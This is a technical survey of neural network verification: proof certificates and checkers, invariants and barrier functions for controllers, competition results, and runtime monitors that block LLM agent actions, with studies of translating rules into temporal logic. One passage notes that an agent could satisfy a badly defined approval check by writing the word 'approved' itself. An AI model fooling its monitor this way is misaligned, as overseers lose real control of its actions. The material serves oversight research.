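Unlike rounding bounds, a proof certificate protects against bugs in the solver, because a user can check it without trusting the solver. Certificates for linear inequalities rely on Farkas' lemma. It implies that a set of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when one can multiply each by a nonnegative number and add the results to get a contradiction, such as 0 < 0.

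Suppose again that both inputs of the maximum network lie between 0 and 1 and the claim is that y ≤ 1. In the branch where x₁ ≥ x₂, a violation would have to satisfy all of these constraints:

| Constraint | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 1 < y | the negated claim |
| y ≤ h₁ + h₂ − h₃ | the output layer |
| h₁ ≤ x₁ − x₂ | the first neuron, active in this branch |
| h₂ ≤ x₂ | the second neuron, since x₂ is not negative |
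| 0 ≤ h₃ | the third neuron |
| x₁ ≤ 1 | the input range |

Multiply each constraint by 1 and add them up:

1 + y + h₁ + h₂ + x₁ < y + h₁ + h₂ − h₃ + x₁ − x₂ + x₂ + h₃ + 1

All the variables and the ones cancel, leaving 0 < 0, so no violation exists in this branch. In the branch where x₁ ≤ x₂, the first neuron gives h₁ ≤ 0 instead, and the input range gives x₂ ≤ 1. With these two replacements, multipliers of 1 again yield 0 < 0.

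The certificate consists of one case split and two lists of six multipliers, all equal to 1. A checker must confirm that the two branches cover every case, that each constraint comes from the query or the branch, and that the sums are right. It doesn't have to search for the splits or the multipliers, which is the hard part of the solver's job.

### Proofs from Marabou

Isac, Barrett and colleagues added certificates to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). They knew of no earlier neural network verifier that could produce proofs of unsatisfiability. Marabou records its search as a tree, with a case split at each fork and a list of multipliers at the end of each branch.

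Marabou's lists are shorter than the one above because they contain multipliers only for equations. In the branch x₁ ≥ x₂, adding the equations y = h₁ + h₂ − h₃, h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = x₂ gives y = x₁ − h₃. The checker then inserts the known bounds x₁ ≤ 1 and h₃ ≥ 0 itself, which gives y ≤ 1.

Some steps need more than linear arithmetic. For example, the shape of ReLU implies that if its output is at most 5, its input is at most 5 too. The certificate records such a step as a lemma with multipliers that prove the bound on the output, and the checker applies a separate rule to get the bound on the input.

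On the ACAS Xu networks, producing certificates made Marabou 5.7% slower on average, and checking a certificate usually took much less time than solving the original query. The certificates' size is a bigger problem. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, the average ACAS Xu certificate contained about 302,000 lists of multipliers, and 57 of 180 queries ran out of memory with 16 gigabytes available.

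Most of these lists are unnecessary, because Marabou stores every lemma it derives, whether or not the final contradiction depends on it. The minimisation algorithm traces back from each contradiction to the lemmas it used, then to the lemmas those used, and deletes the rest. It also deletes lemmas that a contradiction uses but doesn't need. For example, if the constraints add up to 0 ≤ −2 and removing a lemma would weaken this only to 0 ≤ −1, the algorithm can remove the lemma, since 0 ≤ −1 is still impossible.

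For ACAS Xu, the best algorithm reduced the average certificate to about 53,000 lists and the checking time from 66 to 8 seconds. Verification took 8% longer, at 288 seconds. Across six benchmarks, certificates shrank by 37% to 82%, with a reported overhead of 7% to 20%. A simpler variant that only traces dependencies avoided all the memory failures on ACAS Xu. It raised the number of proved queries from 82 to 107, although 29 others reached the five-hour limit.

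Checking a certificate can take longer than solving the query. On one set of image classifiers, solving a query took 1,278 seconds on average before minimisation, and checking the certificate took 1,633. Minimisation cut the checking time to 365 seconds. These classifiers have seven layers of 250 neurons, far fewer neurons than VGG-16. The six benchmarks already include every VNN-COMP benchmark that the proof-producing version of Marabou can reasonably handle.

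### Proofs about a smaller network

Larger networks may need a different kind of certificate. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose proving the property for a smaller network and also proving that the smaller network over-approximates the original.

The verifier makes the smaller network by removing neurons whose outputs vary little. Suppose two neurons always return values between 0.4 and 0.5, and a neuron in the next layer multiplies their outputs by 2 and −1. Together they contribute at least 2·0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3 and at most 2·0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6. The verifier can delete both neurons and let the neuron in the next layer add any number from 0.3 to 0.6 in their place.

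The method first runs an ordinary verifier on the smaller network, without producing certificates. If the verifier finds a false counterexample, the method restores some of the detail and tries again. It produces the two proofs only after the verifier reports "unsatisfiable". Elboher and colleagues expect much smaller certificates, but they describe this as work in progress and have not yet reported measured sizes or overheads to compare with Marabou's.

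### Who checks the checker?

A certificate is only as trustworthy as the program that checks it. Marabou's original checker is written in C++, and *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) notes doubts about its code and its floating-point precision. A checker that rounds might accept a sum that is not quite a contradiction. In the maximum example, the sum is exactly 0 < 0, so any rounding error could determine whether the checker accepts it.

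The paper presents a new checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and formally proves the mathematics behind it, including its use of Farkas' lemma. Proving a whole verifier correct in the same way is usually infeasible because verifiers are much more complex than checkers. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes an earlier version that users could make faster but less reliable by forgoing verified data structures or accepting parts of a certificate unchecked.

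Kaulen and colleagues name requiring certificates in VNN-COMP as a longer-term goal. This would expose many false proofs without anyone having to find a counterexample. It would also, at least at first, disadvantage tools that rely on techniques without a certificate format. Marabou has to switch off some optimisations when it produces proofs.

### What a certificate leaves unchecked

Even a verified checker establishes only that a particular set of constraints has no solution over the real numbers. It doesn't show that the constraints describe the network in the ONNX file, because the certificate doesn't cover the program that reads the file and writes the constraints. If that program translates a convolution incorrectly, the certificate will be a valid proof about a different network. The checker also can't establish that the specification matches what the engineer intended.

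The certificate also does not cover rounding in the deployed network. A certificate could prove that the maximum network is correct for all real inputs, and every checker should accept it, but the 32-bit program would still return 0 instead of 1 for (1, −16,777,216).

A certificate can be combined with a rounding bound, though. For inputs between 0 and 1, the certificate above proves that y ≤ 1 over the real numbers, and the 32-bit output differs from the exact real-number output by at most 2⁻²⁴. The running network therefore never returns more than about 1.00000006, which meets a specification that allows outputs up to 1.001.

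The rounding bound has its own assumptions. Murray checked the theory behind the new method in the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. Murray validated it partly by comparing its real-arithmetic results with those of the verified certifier. The main theory also assumes standard rounding, which TensorFlow does not follow when it replaces extremely small 32-bit results with zero. Murray extended the theory to cover this case, but the extension has no machine-checked proof yet.

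## Can properties that unfold over time be reduced to questions about one step?

Every proof so far concerns one pass through a network, or a few passes that a formula compares. A network that controls a machine runs again and again, and each output changes the next input. A cruise controller, for example, may read the speeds of two cars and the gap between them every tenth of a second and then set the acceleration. The requirement is that the gap never become too small. This is a property of the whole trajectory, the sequence of states that the system passes through. (Linear temporal logic would express it with "always".)

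A solver needs a formula with finitely many copies of the network. Engineers can get one by copying the network once for each time step, or by finding a set of safe states that no single step can leave. A small example shows how both work. Let x be a vehicle's distance in metres from the centre of its lane, with negative numbers for the left side. At each step, the position changes to

x′ = x + N(x) + d

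where N(x) is the steering correction and d is a disturbance, such as wind, of at most D in either direction. The controller has two ReLU neurons:

N(x) = −0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x)

At most one of the two is active, and in both cases N(x) = −0.5x, so x′ = 0.5x + d. The vehicle starts at most 0.5 metres from the centre, and any position more than 1 metre away is unsafe.

### Unrolling

Unrolling means writing out the network once per time step. A violation within two steps is a solution of

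|x₀| ≤ 0.5 ∧ x₁ = x₀ + N(x₀) + d₀ ∧ x₂ = x₁ + N(x₁) + d₁ ∧ (|x₁| > 1 ∨ |x₂| > 1)

where d₀ and d₁ lie between −D and D. If D is 0.6, the vehicle can be 0.25 + 0.6 = 0.85 metres away after one step and 0.425 + 0.6 = 1.025 metres away after two, so the formula is satisfiable. A one-step formula would have missed this violation. If D is 0.501, the first violation takes eight steps, and a proof for seven steps would succeed.

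The formula also grows with the time covered. For a cruise controller with 100 neurons that acts every tenth of a second, covering five seconds takes 50 copies of the network, or 5,000 neurons. For a pole-balancing controller that acts every 0.02 seconds, covering ten seconds takes 500 copies. Unrolling is therefore good at finding early violations, but it cannot prove that a system stays safe indefinitely.

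### Invariants

An invariant is a set of states that the system cannot leave once it is inside. To prove safety for all time, it is enough to find a set I that meets three conditions:

- Every starting state is in I.
- If x is in I, then x′ is in I for every permitted disturbance.
- No state in I is unsafe.

The system starts in I, each step keeps it there, and I contains no unsafe states, so by induction the system never reaches one. Only the condition on steps involves the network, and that condition needs only one copy of the network.

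For the vehicle, let I be the set |x| ≤ 1. It contains the starting states and excludes the unsafe ones. The solver then looks for a step that leaves it:

|x| ≤ 1 ∧ |d| ≤ D ∧ x′ = x + N(x) + d ∧ |x′| > 1

If D is 0.4, then |x′| is at most 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, so the formula is unsatisfiable and the vehicle stays in its lane forever. If D is 0.6, the solver can return x = 1 and d = 0.6, which give x′ = 1.1, and the proof fails. The proof works only if D is at most 0.5.

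A failed proof of this kind doesn't always mean the system is unsafe. Suppose the lane were wider, so that only positions beyond 1.5 metres were unsafe. With D = 0.6, the set |x| ≤ 1 would still fail, but |x| ≤ 1.2 would work, because 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. The counterexample would only show that the first set was the wrong choice. In the original lane, though, the system is unsafe, as the two-step formula showed.

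The hard part is therefore finding a suitable set. One number is enough to define it here, but a model of an aeroplane can have twelve state variables, and the set may need a curved boundary. An older approach divides the state space into cells and searches the resulting graph, but ten cells for each of twelve variables makes a trillion cells.

### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

The sign of a barrier function, also called a barrier certificate, describes an invariant. For the vehicle, h(x) = 1 − |x| is at least 0 exactly when |x| ≤ 1. *Closure Certificates* (2023) describes barrier certificates as the functional counterpart of inductive invariants.

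In continuous time there is no next state, so the condition on steps becomes a condition on how fast h changes. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* requires h to change at a rate of at least −α·h(x) wherever h(x) ≥ 0, for some positive number α. With α = 2, h can fall at a rate of up to 0.2 where it equals 0.1, and it cannot fall at the boundary, where it equals 0.

Before the controller is fixed, an engineer may want to know whether a safe action exists in every state. This question has the form "for every state x there is an action u", the alternation of quantifiers that made verification harder earlier. The tutorial removes it for systems in which u enters linearly and comes from a region with flat sides. A linear expression takes its largest value at a corner of such a region, so the verifier checks only the corners. If u ranges from −1 to 1, it checks −1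 and 1.

A Lyapunov function proves that the system settles at a target. It is 0 at the target and positive elsewhere, and each step reduces it by at least a fixed fraction κ:

V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x)

Without wind, V(x) = |x| satisfies this with κ = 0.5, since each step halves the distance. With wind, the vehicle can't settle exactly at the centre. In this example, the tutorial's theorem for bounded disturbances allows V to exceed the limit above by |d|. If V starts at or below ρ, it stays at or below ρ as long as D/κ ≤ ρ. With ρ = 1, D = 0.4 meets this condition because 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, but D = 0.6 doesn't because 0.6/0.5 = 1.2.

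The verifier α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as input regions, but the set V(x) < ρ usually has a curved boundary. Requiring V to decrease everywhere in a surrounding box would often fail near the corners, even for a good function. In the tutorial, the verifier therefore has to prove that, for every x in the box, either V(x) ≥ ρ, or V decreases and x′ stays in the box.

### Certificates proposed by training

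For systems described by polynomials, engineers have long used sum-of-squares optimisation to search for barrier functions. Using a neural network as the barrier function allows many more candidates, and training can find the network's weights. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) calls the resulting certificate a neural proof. Training on samples of the system's behaviour produces a candidate certificate, such as a barrier or Lyapunov function, and an SMT solver checks the conditions using the full model. The proof's soundness doesn't depend on the training, because a bad candidate fails the check.

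If the check fails, the solver returns a state that violates a condition, and training continues with that state added to the training samples. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes this loop and a variant that replaces the trained network with a simpler one before each check.

The loop doesn't always end. Suppose the learner looks for an invariant |x| ≤ c for the vehicle with D = 0.4 and starts with c = 0.5. The solver finds a step to 0.65, so the learner raises c to 0.65. The solver then finds a step to 0.725, then 0.7625, and so on. The values approach 0.8 but never reach it, so every proposal fails. A learner that jumped to c = 0.9 would succeed at once, because no step from |x| ≤ 0.9 goes beyond 0.85.

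Designers can also build some conditions into the certificate. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026), the form of the network guarantees that V is positive away from the target, so the solver only has to check that V decreases. For example, for any network φ, |φ(x) − φ(0)| + 0.1·|x| is 0 at x = 0 and positive everywhere else.

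Checking is still the bottleneck for large certificates. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) notes that most methods for learning controllers together with barrier functions rely on SMT solvers, which scale poorly to deep networks. Bound propagation may help. In the VNN-COMP 2025 report by Kaulen and colleagues, the α,β-CROWN team says that a new way of discarding parts of the search cut the time for verifying neural Lyapunov functions by more than half, though this is the team's own figure.

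### Other temporal specifications

Some specifications concern what must eventually happen, and one-step conditions can prove these too. Suppose the vehicle may start up to 10 metres away, D is 0.4, and the specification is that from some point on it always stays within 0.9 metres of the centre. A violation would be a trajectory that exceeds 0.9 infinitely often. To rule this out, take

V(x) = max(0, |x| − 0.8)

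Each step at least halves V, so V never rises, and it falls by more than 0.05 whenever |x| > 0.9. Both facts concern a single step. V starts at 9.2 or less and can't go below 0, so |x| can exceed 0.9 on at most 184 steps.

More complicated specifications require the verifier to remember earlier steps. To check that every request gets an answer, for example, it must track whether a request is still waiting. The usual method is to translate the negated temporal formula into a Büchi automaton, which accepts exactly the trajectories that violate the specification, and run it alongside the system. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) states that the system satisfies the original formula if a suitable ranking function, like V above, exists for the combined system and automaton.

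A function of the current state alone can be too restrictive for this purpose. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, calls the approach inherently conservative for properties beyond safety. Closure certificates instead use a function T of two states, with T(x, y) ≥ 0 whenever the system can get from x to y. In *Interpolation-Inspired Closure Certificates* (2026), two of the conditions are that T(x, x′) ≥ 0, where x′ is the next state after x, and that T(x′, y) ≥ 0 implies T(x, y) ≥ 0. A third requires T, measured from a starting state, to fall by a fixed amount between visits to the automaton's accepting states. T can't fall below 0 for reachable states, so the system can visit the accepting states only finitely many times. Using two states doubles the number of state variables, to 24 for the aeroplane.

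If the disturbances are random, the certificate only has to decrease on average. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trained controllers and certificates together for four systems with random noise, including a version of the Lorenz system, which is chaotic even without noise. Each controller had to have at least a 95% chance of reaching a goal while avoiding unsafe states. The method found a controller and a certificate for all four systems, and the controllers succeeded in every simulation. The certificates guarantee only the 95%, but that guarantee applies to the whole model, not just the simulated runs.

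Reinforcement learning may offer another source of certificates. It trains a controller to collect rewards and usually estimates a value function, the total reward expected from each state, with later rewards counting for less. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that this function yields a certificate for temporal specifications, given suitable rewards and conditions on how long the system takes to reach rewarded states. For example, if rewards are at most 1 and each counts for 0.9 times the one before, the total is at most 10, and the certificate is 10 minus the value function. This certificate falls on average as the system approaches a rewarded state. The theorem covers continuous systems, but the experiments used only small grid worlds in which the value function can be computed exactly. A trained network would only approximate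 it, so a solver would still have to check the certificate.

### Reachable sets

Many tools for controlled systems compute reachable states instead of searching for a certificate. They start with the set of initial states, over-approximate the set of states the system can reach in one step, and repeat the calculation from that new set. If no set up to time T contains an unsafe state, the system is safe until T. Like unrolling, this gives a bounded proof, but the tool handles one copy of the network at a time.

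The errors can accumulate quickly. Suppose the vehicle's position lies between −r and r and D is 0.4. Plain intervals treat x and the two ReLUs as independent, so the bound on the position at the next step is r + 0.5r + 0.4. Starting from r = 0.5, the bound grows to 1.15 after one step and about 74 after ten, although the vehicle always stays less than 0.8 metres from the centre.

Keeping track of the dependence on x solves the problem here. Since ReLU(x) ≥ x and ReLU(−x) ≤ (r − x)/2,

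x′ ≤ x − 0.5x + 0.25·(r − x) + d = 0.25x + 0.25r + d ≤ 0.5r + 0.4

which is the exact bound. It also shows how a reachable set can give an unbounded proof. If r is 1, the next set is |x| ≤ 0.9, which lies inside the set |x| ≤ 1, so the larger set is an invariant.

Physical systems move continuously between control steps, so the tools also need to bound the solutions of differential equations. One common method uses a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an interval that contains its error.

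### The 2026 competition for controlled systems

ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition among tools that verify physical systems, has a category for systems with neural controllers. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give the results of its eighth edition. Four tools took part: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. CROWN-Reach combines bounds from the α,β-CROWN family with Taylor models. The 12 benchmarks contain 23 separate questions:

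| Benchmark | Requirement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Keep a safe gap for 5 s | Proved |
| Cart with rotating arm (3 controllers) | Stay in or reach a region | All 3 proved |
| Unicycle | Reach a target within 10 s | Proved |
| Vertical collision avoidance (8 cases) | Avoid a near-collision for 10 steps | 3 proved, 5 refuted |
| Single pendulum | Keep the angle in range from 0.5 to 1 s | Proved |
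| Double pendulum (2 controllers) | Stay in range for up to 1 s | 1 proved, 1 refuted |
| Aeroplane | Stay in range for 2 s | Refuted |
| Attitude control | Avoid a region for 3 s | Proved |
| Quadrotor | Reach and hold a height within 5 s | Proved |
| Spacecraft docking | Obey a speed limit for 40 s | Open |
| Robot navigation (2 controllers) | Avoid an obstacle and reach a goal in 6 s | Both proved |
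| Cart and pole | Keep the pole balanced from 8 to 10 s | Open |

A question counts as settled in the table if at least one tool proved or refuted the property for the full set of starting states. That gives 14 proofs and 7 refutations. CROWN-Reach settled all 21, but it took almost an hour to prove the quadrotor property, for which it split the starting states into 1,024 pieces. CORA proved the same property in 33 seconds. JuliaReach could prove it only after shrinking the range of each of six variables to a hundredth of its original size, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume. CORA settled all but one of the 21 questions, a double-pendulum property that CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both proved.

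CORA did prove the cart-and-pole property when each starting range was cut to 40% of its original width, which leaves under 3% of the four-dimensional volume. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the controller's high frequency is the problem, because every step makes the over-approximation looser. They attribute the docking benchmark's difficulty to its specification, which uses squares and square roots to calculate the speed limit from the distance to the other spacecraft. The docking controller appears to work in simulations, but CORA's reachable set grows uncontrollably.

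Training also affects these results. The two navigation controllers have the same structure, but one was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and the other was trained on sets of states. CORA took 412 seconds on the first and 2.3 seconds on the second.

None of the controllers has more than a thousand neurons, far fewer than VGG-16 has. The networks are small because the tools must bound the network and the physics together, many times in a row. Progress has also been slow. The *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) described five tools on 12 benchmarks. The 2026 edition reused those benchmarks, and the four returning tools settled essentially the same questions as before. The main improvement was in speed. JuliaReach, for example, cut its time on one double-pendulum question from 40 minutes to 14.

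### The model of the environment

The vehicle's network was the same for D = 0.4 and D = 0.6, yet only one of the two proofs succeeded. The proofs differed only in their assumption about the wind, and checking the network cannot show which assumption is right. The equation of motion is also an assumption. If the vehicle responded to steering four times as strongly as the model predicts, the next position would be −x + d. Even with D = 0.4, the vehicle could then go from 0.5 metres on one side to 0.9 on the other, and from there to 1.3 on the first side. A proof that uses any model of the world, including the far larger ones that some researchers propose for advanced AI, depends on assumptions that checking the network cannot confirm.

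The collision-avoidance benchmark shows the effect on a more realistic system. A network advises a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot may follow the advice with different accelerations. For an aircraft that starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety for a pilot who always picks the middle acceleration, and refuted it for one who always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together. The original specification requires safety for every choice the pilot could make. Even a proof for the second pilot might not establish that, because a choice that looks safer at one step may lead to worse advice at the next.

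The result can also depend on how a tool models the controller's timing. The other three tools model a controller that reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its output until the next reading, while immrax models one that responds continuously. Those three tools proved the single-pendulum property, but immrax found a violation. The other tools also proved the attitude control property. For immrax, the report's table lists a refutation but the text describes a successful verification, so its result on that property is unclear.

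If engineers have no equations for a system, they can train a certificate on observed behaviour. The survey of data-driven methods describes a neural closure certificate trained this way. It covers states outside the data if the system's behaviour changes between nearby states no faster than an assumed limit. Engineers therefore assume that the equations are smooth instead of assuming the equations themselves, and a finite set of observations can't confirm either assumption.

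Engineers can at least monitor some assumptions during operation. The vehicle can calculate each disturbance from two successive positions, since d = x′ − x − N(x). As long as all earlier disturbances were at most 0.4, the vehicle is less than 0.8 metres from the centre, and a single gust of 0.6 leaves it less than 1 metre from the centre, still inside the invariant. The proof then applies again if later disturbances are at most 0.4. A second gust of 0.6 immediately after the first could push the vehicle out of the lane.

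## Can rules in ordinary language be turned into logic for language-model systems?

A vehicle can check during operation that the wind stays within the limit its proof assumed. Engineers can use the same idea for systems about which nobody can prove much in advance. One such system is an agent, a program in which a large language model chooses actions like sending an email or running code. Engineers leave the model unverified and put a small program, called a monitor, between the model and its tools. Whenever the model proposes an action, the monitor evaluates a formula on that action and the events before it. The monitor allows the action if the formula is true and blocks it otherwise. The model's size makes no difference because the monitor doesn't examine the model's internals.

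Companies write rules such as "never send a customer record outside the company without prior approval" in ordinary language, so someone has to translate them into formulas.

### One rule and one bit of memory

Let send(r) mean that the agent sends record r to an outside address, and approve(r) that an authorised person approves sending it. In the temporal logic used earlier for transformers, P means "at some earlier step" and H means "now and at every earlier step". For each record r, the rule becomes

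H(send(r) ⇒ P approve(r))

The monitor doesn't have to store the history to check this. It keeps one bit for each record, which starts at 0, and does two things at every step:

- If the agent proposes to send r and the bit is 0, the monitor blocks the action.
- If someone approves r, the monitor then sets the bit to 1.

At each check, record r's bit equals P approve(r), because an approval happened before step n + 1 exactly when it happened before step n or at step n. The monitor checks the bit before updating it, so an approval in the same step as the sending doesn't count as prior. A million records need 125 kilobytes. One bit per record is the minimum, since the monitor has to distinguish a record with an approval from one without.

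The operator "since" works the same way. "φ since ψ" is true at step n + 1 exactly when ψ was true at step n, or φ and "φ since ψ" were both true at step n. A monitor can therefore check any formula about the past by storing one bit per temporal operator, however long the agent runs.

### Which approval, and for how long?

The English rule doesn't specify whether an approval covers one record or all of them, or when it expires. A formula has to settle both questions:

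| Reading of the rule | Condition for sending r | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| One approval covers every record | P approve | 1 bit in total |
| An approval of r lasts forever | P approve(r) | 1 bit per record |
| It lasts until someone withdraws it | ¬withdraw(r) since approve(r) | 1 bit per record |
| It covers one sending | ¬send(r) since approve(r) | 1 bit per record |
| It lasts ten steps | approve(r) at one of the last ten steps | 4 bits per record |

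Suppose someone approves record 17, and the agent then tries to send record 17 twice and record 42 once. If one approval covers everything, the monitor allows all three attempts. If an approval covers one attempt, the monitor allows only the first. Under the other three readings, it allows both attempts to send record 17 and blocks record 42. The rule's author probably meant one of these readings, but a translator can't tell which from the sentence.

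The propositions need definitions too. "Outside the company" may or may not include a contractor with a company email address. If approve(r) becomes true whenever a message contains the word "approved", the model can make it true by writing that message itself. A rule about "offensive" emails would need a proposition that nobody knows how to define exactly.

### Prohibitions and demands

Newcomb and Ochoa's study of translation by language models, *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), mentions the usual distinction between safety properties (something bad never happens) and liveness properties (something good eventually happens). A monitor that can only block actions can enforce many safety properties but no liveness properties.

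If an agent violates the approval rule, it does so at a particular step, and nothing later can undo the violation. The monitor has all the information it needs at that step, and blocking the action prevents the violation, so the formula stays true if it was true before.

By contrast, the monitor can never report a violation of the rule "every complaint eventually gets a reply", because no finite run violates it. If a complaint has gone unanswered for a thousand steps, the reply could still come at step 1,001. The monitor can't enforce the rule by blocking actions either, since blocking an action can't produce a reply. The ranking functions in the previous section could prove that something eventually happens because they came with a model of how the system moves, but nobody has such a model of what a language model will do next.

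With a deadline, as in "every complaint gets a reply within 100 steps", a rule has a definite moment of violation that a monitor can detect. To prevent the violation, the monitor would have to act itself, for example by sending a standard reply or alerting a human colleague. Some prohibitions can't be enforced by the monitor either, such as "no customer ever sends us an unencrypted record", because the customer's action doesn't pass through it.

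Demands can also conflict with prohibitions. Suppose one rule requires the agent to delete a customer's data within 30 days of a request, and another forbids deletion without approval. If no approval arrives in that time, no monitor can enforce both rules.

### How accurately models translate rules

*Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) measures the parts of translation separately. Lifting replaces phrases with placeholders, so the approval rule becomes "never prop_1 without prior prop_2". A translator then turns this sentence into a formula. Grounding ties each placeholder to something the system can observe, such as a call to the email tool with an outside address. English and colleagues found that existing methods were accurate at lifting and at translating the lifted sentence, but struggled with grounding.

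Their benchmark has only 43 formula patterns. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) tested models made by others on a wider range of formulas. They generated 897 different formulas at random and added rewritten versions of many of them, for 1,475 in total. Fixed grammar rules turned each formula into English, and three language models each paraphrased the English, which gave 5,900 pairs of sentence and formula. They counted a translation as correct if it was logically equivalent to the original formula.

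Claude Opus 4.7 translated 68% of the sentences correctly without examples in the prompt and 69% with a few. GPT-5.5 reached 63% and 67%, and the weakest of the five models reached 45% and 47%. Accuracy fell as formulas became larger or nested more temporal operators. All of these sentences used placeholders. When Bayat and colleagues replaced the placeholders with instructions for a robot moving between coloured regions, Claude Opus 4.7 translated only 48% correctly.

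Faulty paraphrases caused some of the errors. Bayat and colleagues reviewed the paraphrases that every model had mistranslated and rewrote 29% of all paraphrases, which raised the average score by about ten percentage points. They didn't check the paraphrases that at least one model was scored as translating correctly, so the review could hardly have lowered any scores. Random formulas are also more convoluted than most company rules.

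Newcomb and Ochoa had six models translate each of 15 requirements from real software documents five times, then judged the 450 formulas by hand. On a single attempt, the models were right between 63% (GPT 5-mini) and 83% (GPT 5.2) of the time. Results varied much more between requirements than between models. Every attempt succeeded for two of the requirements, but only 17% succeeded for a rule about when operators may manually override a system, and 27% for a rule that only the person who started a call may talk. The last two are rules about permission, as is the approval rule.

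*NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) presents a system built to translate requirements from ordinary language into temporal logic. Each requirement comes with definitions of its propositions, such as "p: lane departure detected". A 3-billion-parameter language model first rewrites the requirement in restricted English, such as "always, if p, then eventually q", and a parser converts that into temporal logic. A program then checks the formula for certain faults, and a repair module tries to fix any formula that fails. Training rewarded the model for formulas that passed these checks.

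On held-out requirements from 13 fields, including aerospace and medical devices, 27.8% of the formulas were equivalent to the reference formula. GPT-4o reached 14.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 15.4% when each was given five examples. Both models date from 2024, so the comparison doesn't show how current models would do. The test was stricter than Newcomb and Ochoa's, because a formula that matched another reasonable reading of an ambiguous requirement counted as wrong.

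Even the best of these figures is too low for unsupervised use. If a model translates each rule correctly with 83% probability and its errors are independent, it gets all ten rules of a short policy right only 16% of the time.

### Errors that pass the checks

Some errors are easy to catch automatically. If a formula is unsatisfiable, as with "the agent eventually sends r and never sends r", either the translation is wrong or the rule is contradictory. A nontriviality check rejects formulas that no sequence of events can violate, such as send(r) ⇒ send(r), because they forbid nothing.

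In NeuroNL2LTL, 86% of outputs passed both checks, but only 27.8% were correct. Quansah and Bonnah report that parsing and the two checks caught 28.4% of the wrong formulas. The other 71.6% were consistent and nontrivial but had the wrong meaning. (These figures don't quite agree with the 86% pass rate, since they imply that about 80% of outputs passed.) In a sample of 100 such errors, the most common fault, at 41%, was wrong scope, such as writing "(p until q) ⇒ r" for "p until (q ⇒ r)".

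Reversing the implication in the approval rule gives an error of this kind:

H(P approve(r) ⇒ send(r))

Once someone has approved r, this formula requires the agent to send it at every later step. Some sequences satisfy the formula and others violate it, so it passes both checks. But it also allows the agent to send a record that nobody has approved, because the left side of the implication is then false. Newcomb and Ochoa found the same mistake in the rule about manual override. The requirement allows an override except under two conditions, which they call EMCON and HERO. GPT 5-mini wrote a formula meaning "if automatic selection is active and neither condition holds, an override is permitted at the next step". This formula never forbids an override, even when one of the conditions holds.

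Translating the formula back into English may reveal such errors. The system by Bayat and colleagues does this with fixed rules, and the user has to confirm the translation before anything runs. The reversed formula would read roughly "at every step, if someone approved r earlier, then the agent sends r". A careful reader would notice the mistake, but the translation of a long formula can be as hard to follow as the formula itself.

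Automating the comparison works less well. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) examined wrong formulas that get the same "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable" verdict from an SMT solver as a reference formula but aren't equivalent to it. These were not temporal formulas. The paper measured how often a method scored a correct formula above one of these wrong ones, where guessing achieves 50%. A method based on back-translation achieved 57.8%. On a larger set of formulas, translating each problem five times and trusting the most common answer achieved 86.3%, and a language model that Singh and colleagues trained for the task achieved 96.1%. The model's training labels came from comparisons with reference formulas, so it can't be relied on to catch mistakes that the reference formulas share.

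Another way to check a formula is to test it on example sequences. English and colleagues include two with every formula in their benchmark, one that should satisfy it and one that should violate it. For the approval rule, a single test in which the agent sends a record without approval exposes the reversed formula. But this test doesn't show whether one approval covers every record. Checking that requires a test with two records, which the person writing the tests has to think to include.

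### Systems published or in use

*AgentSpec*, which Wang, Poskitt and Sun published in 2025, is a language for rules that a monitor applies while an agent runs. Each rule names an event that triggers it, conditions to check and a response. In one example, when an agent is about to transfer money to someone who isn't a family member, the monitor prompts the user to confirm. Other responses stop the agent, run a fixed action or prompt the language model to reconsider. The language has no temporal operators, so for the approval rule, a programmer would write a separate function that looks up the record's bit.

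Wang and colleagues tested the rules on a code-writing agent that received risky instructions. According to their table, the agent tried to run 422 programs and the rules flagged 333, or 79%. The rules flagged nothing in two categories, where Wang and colleagues found the agent's code didn't contain the flaw the test was meant to produce. Without those categories, the share is 91%, in line with their claim of over 90%. They inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless.

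The rules stopped a simulated household robot from completing any hazardous tasks in all ten categories, but the share of safe tasks it completed also fell, from 58.6% to 54.3%. Wang and colleagues had written the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test data, so these results don't show how well the rules handle risks nobody foresaw. They also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules from a few examples and tested those on new cases. For the robot, 95.6% of the tasks these rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71.0% of the hazardous tasks.

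Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a service that checks a chatbot's answers instead of an agent's actions. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a customer uploads a document, such as a leave policy, and language models extract variables and logical rules from it. When the chatbot answers a question, a language model translates the question and answer into values for the variables, and the service checks these against the rules.

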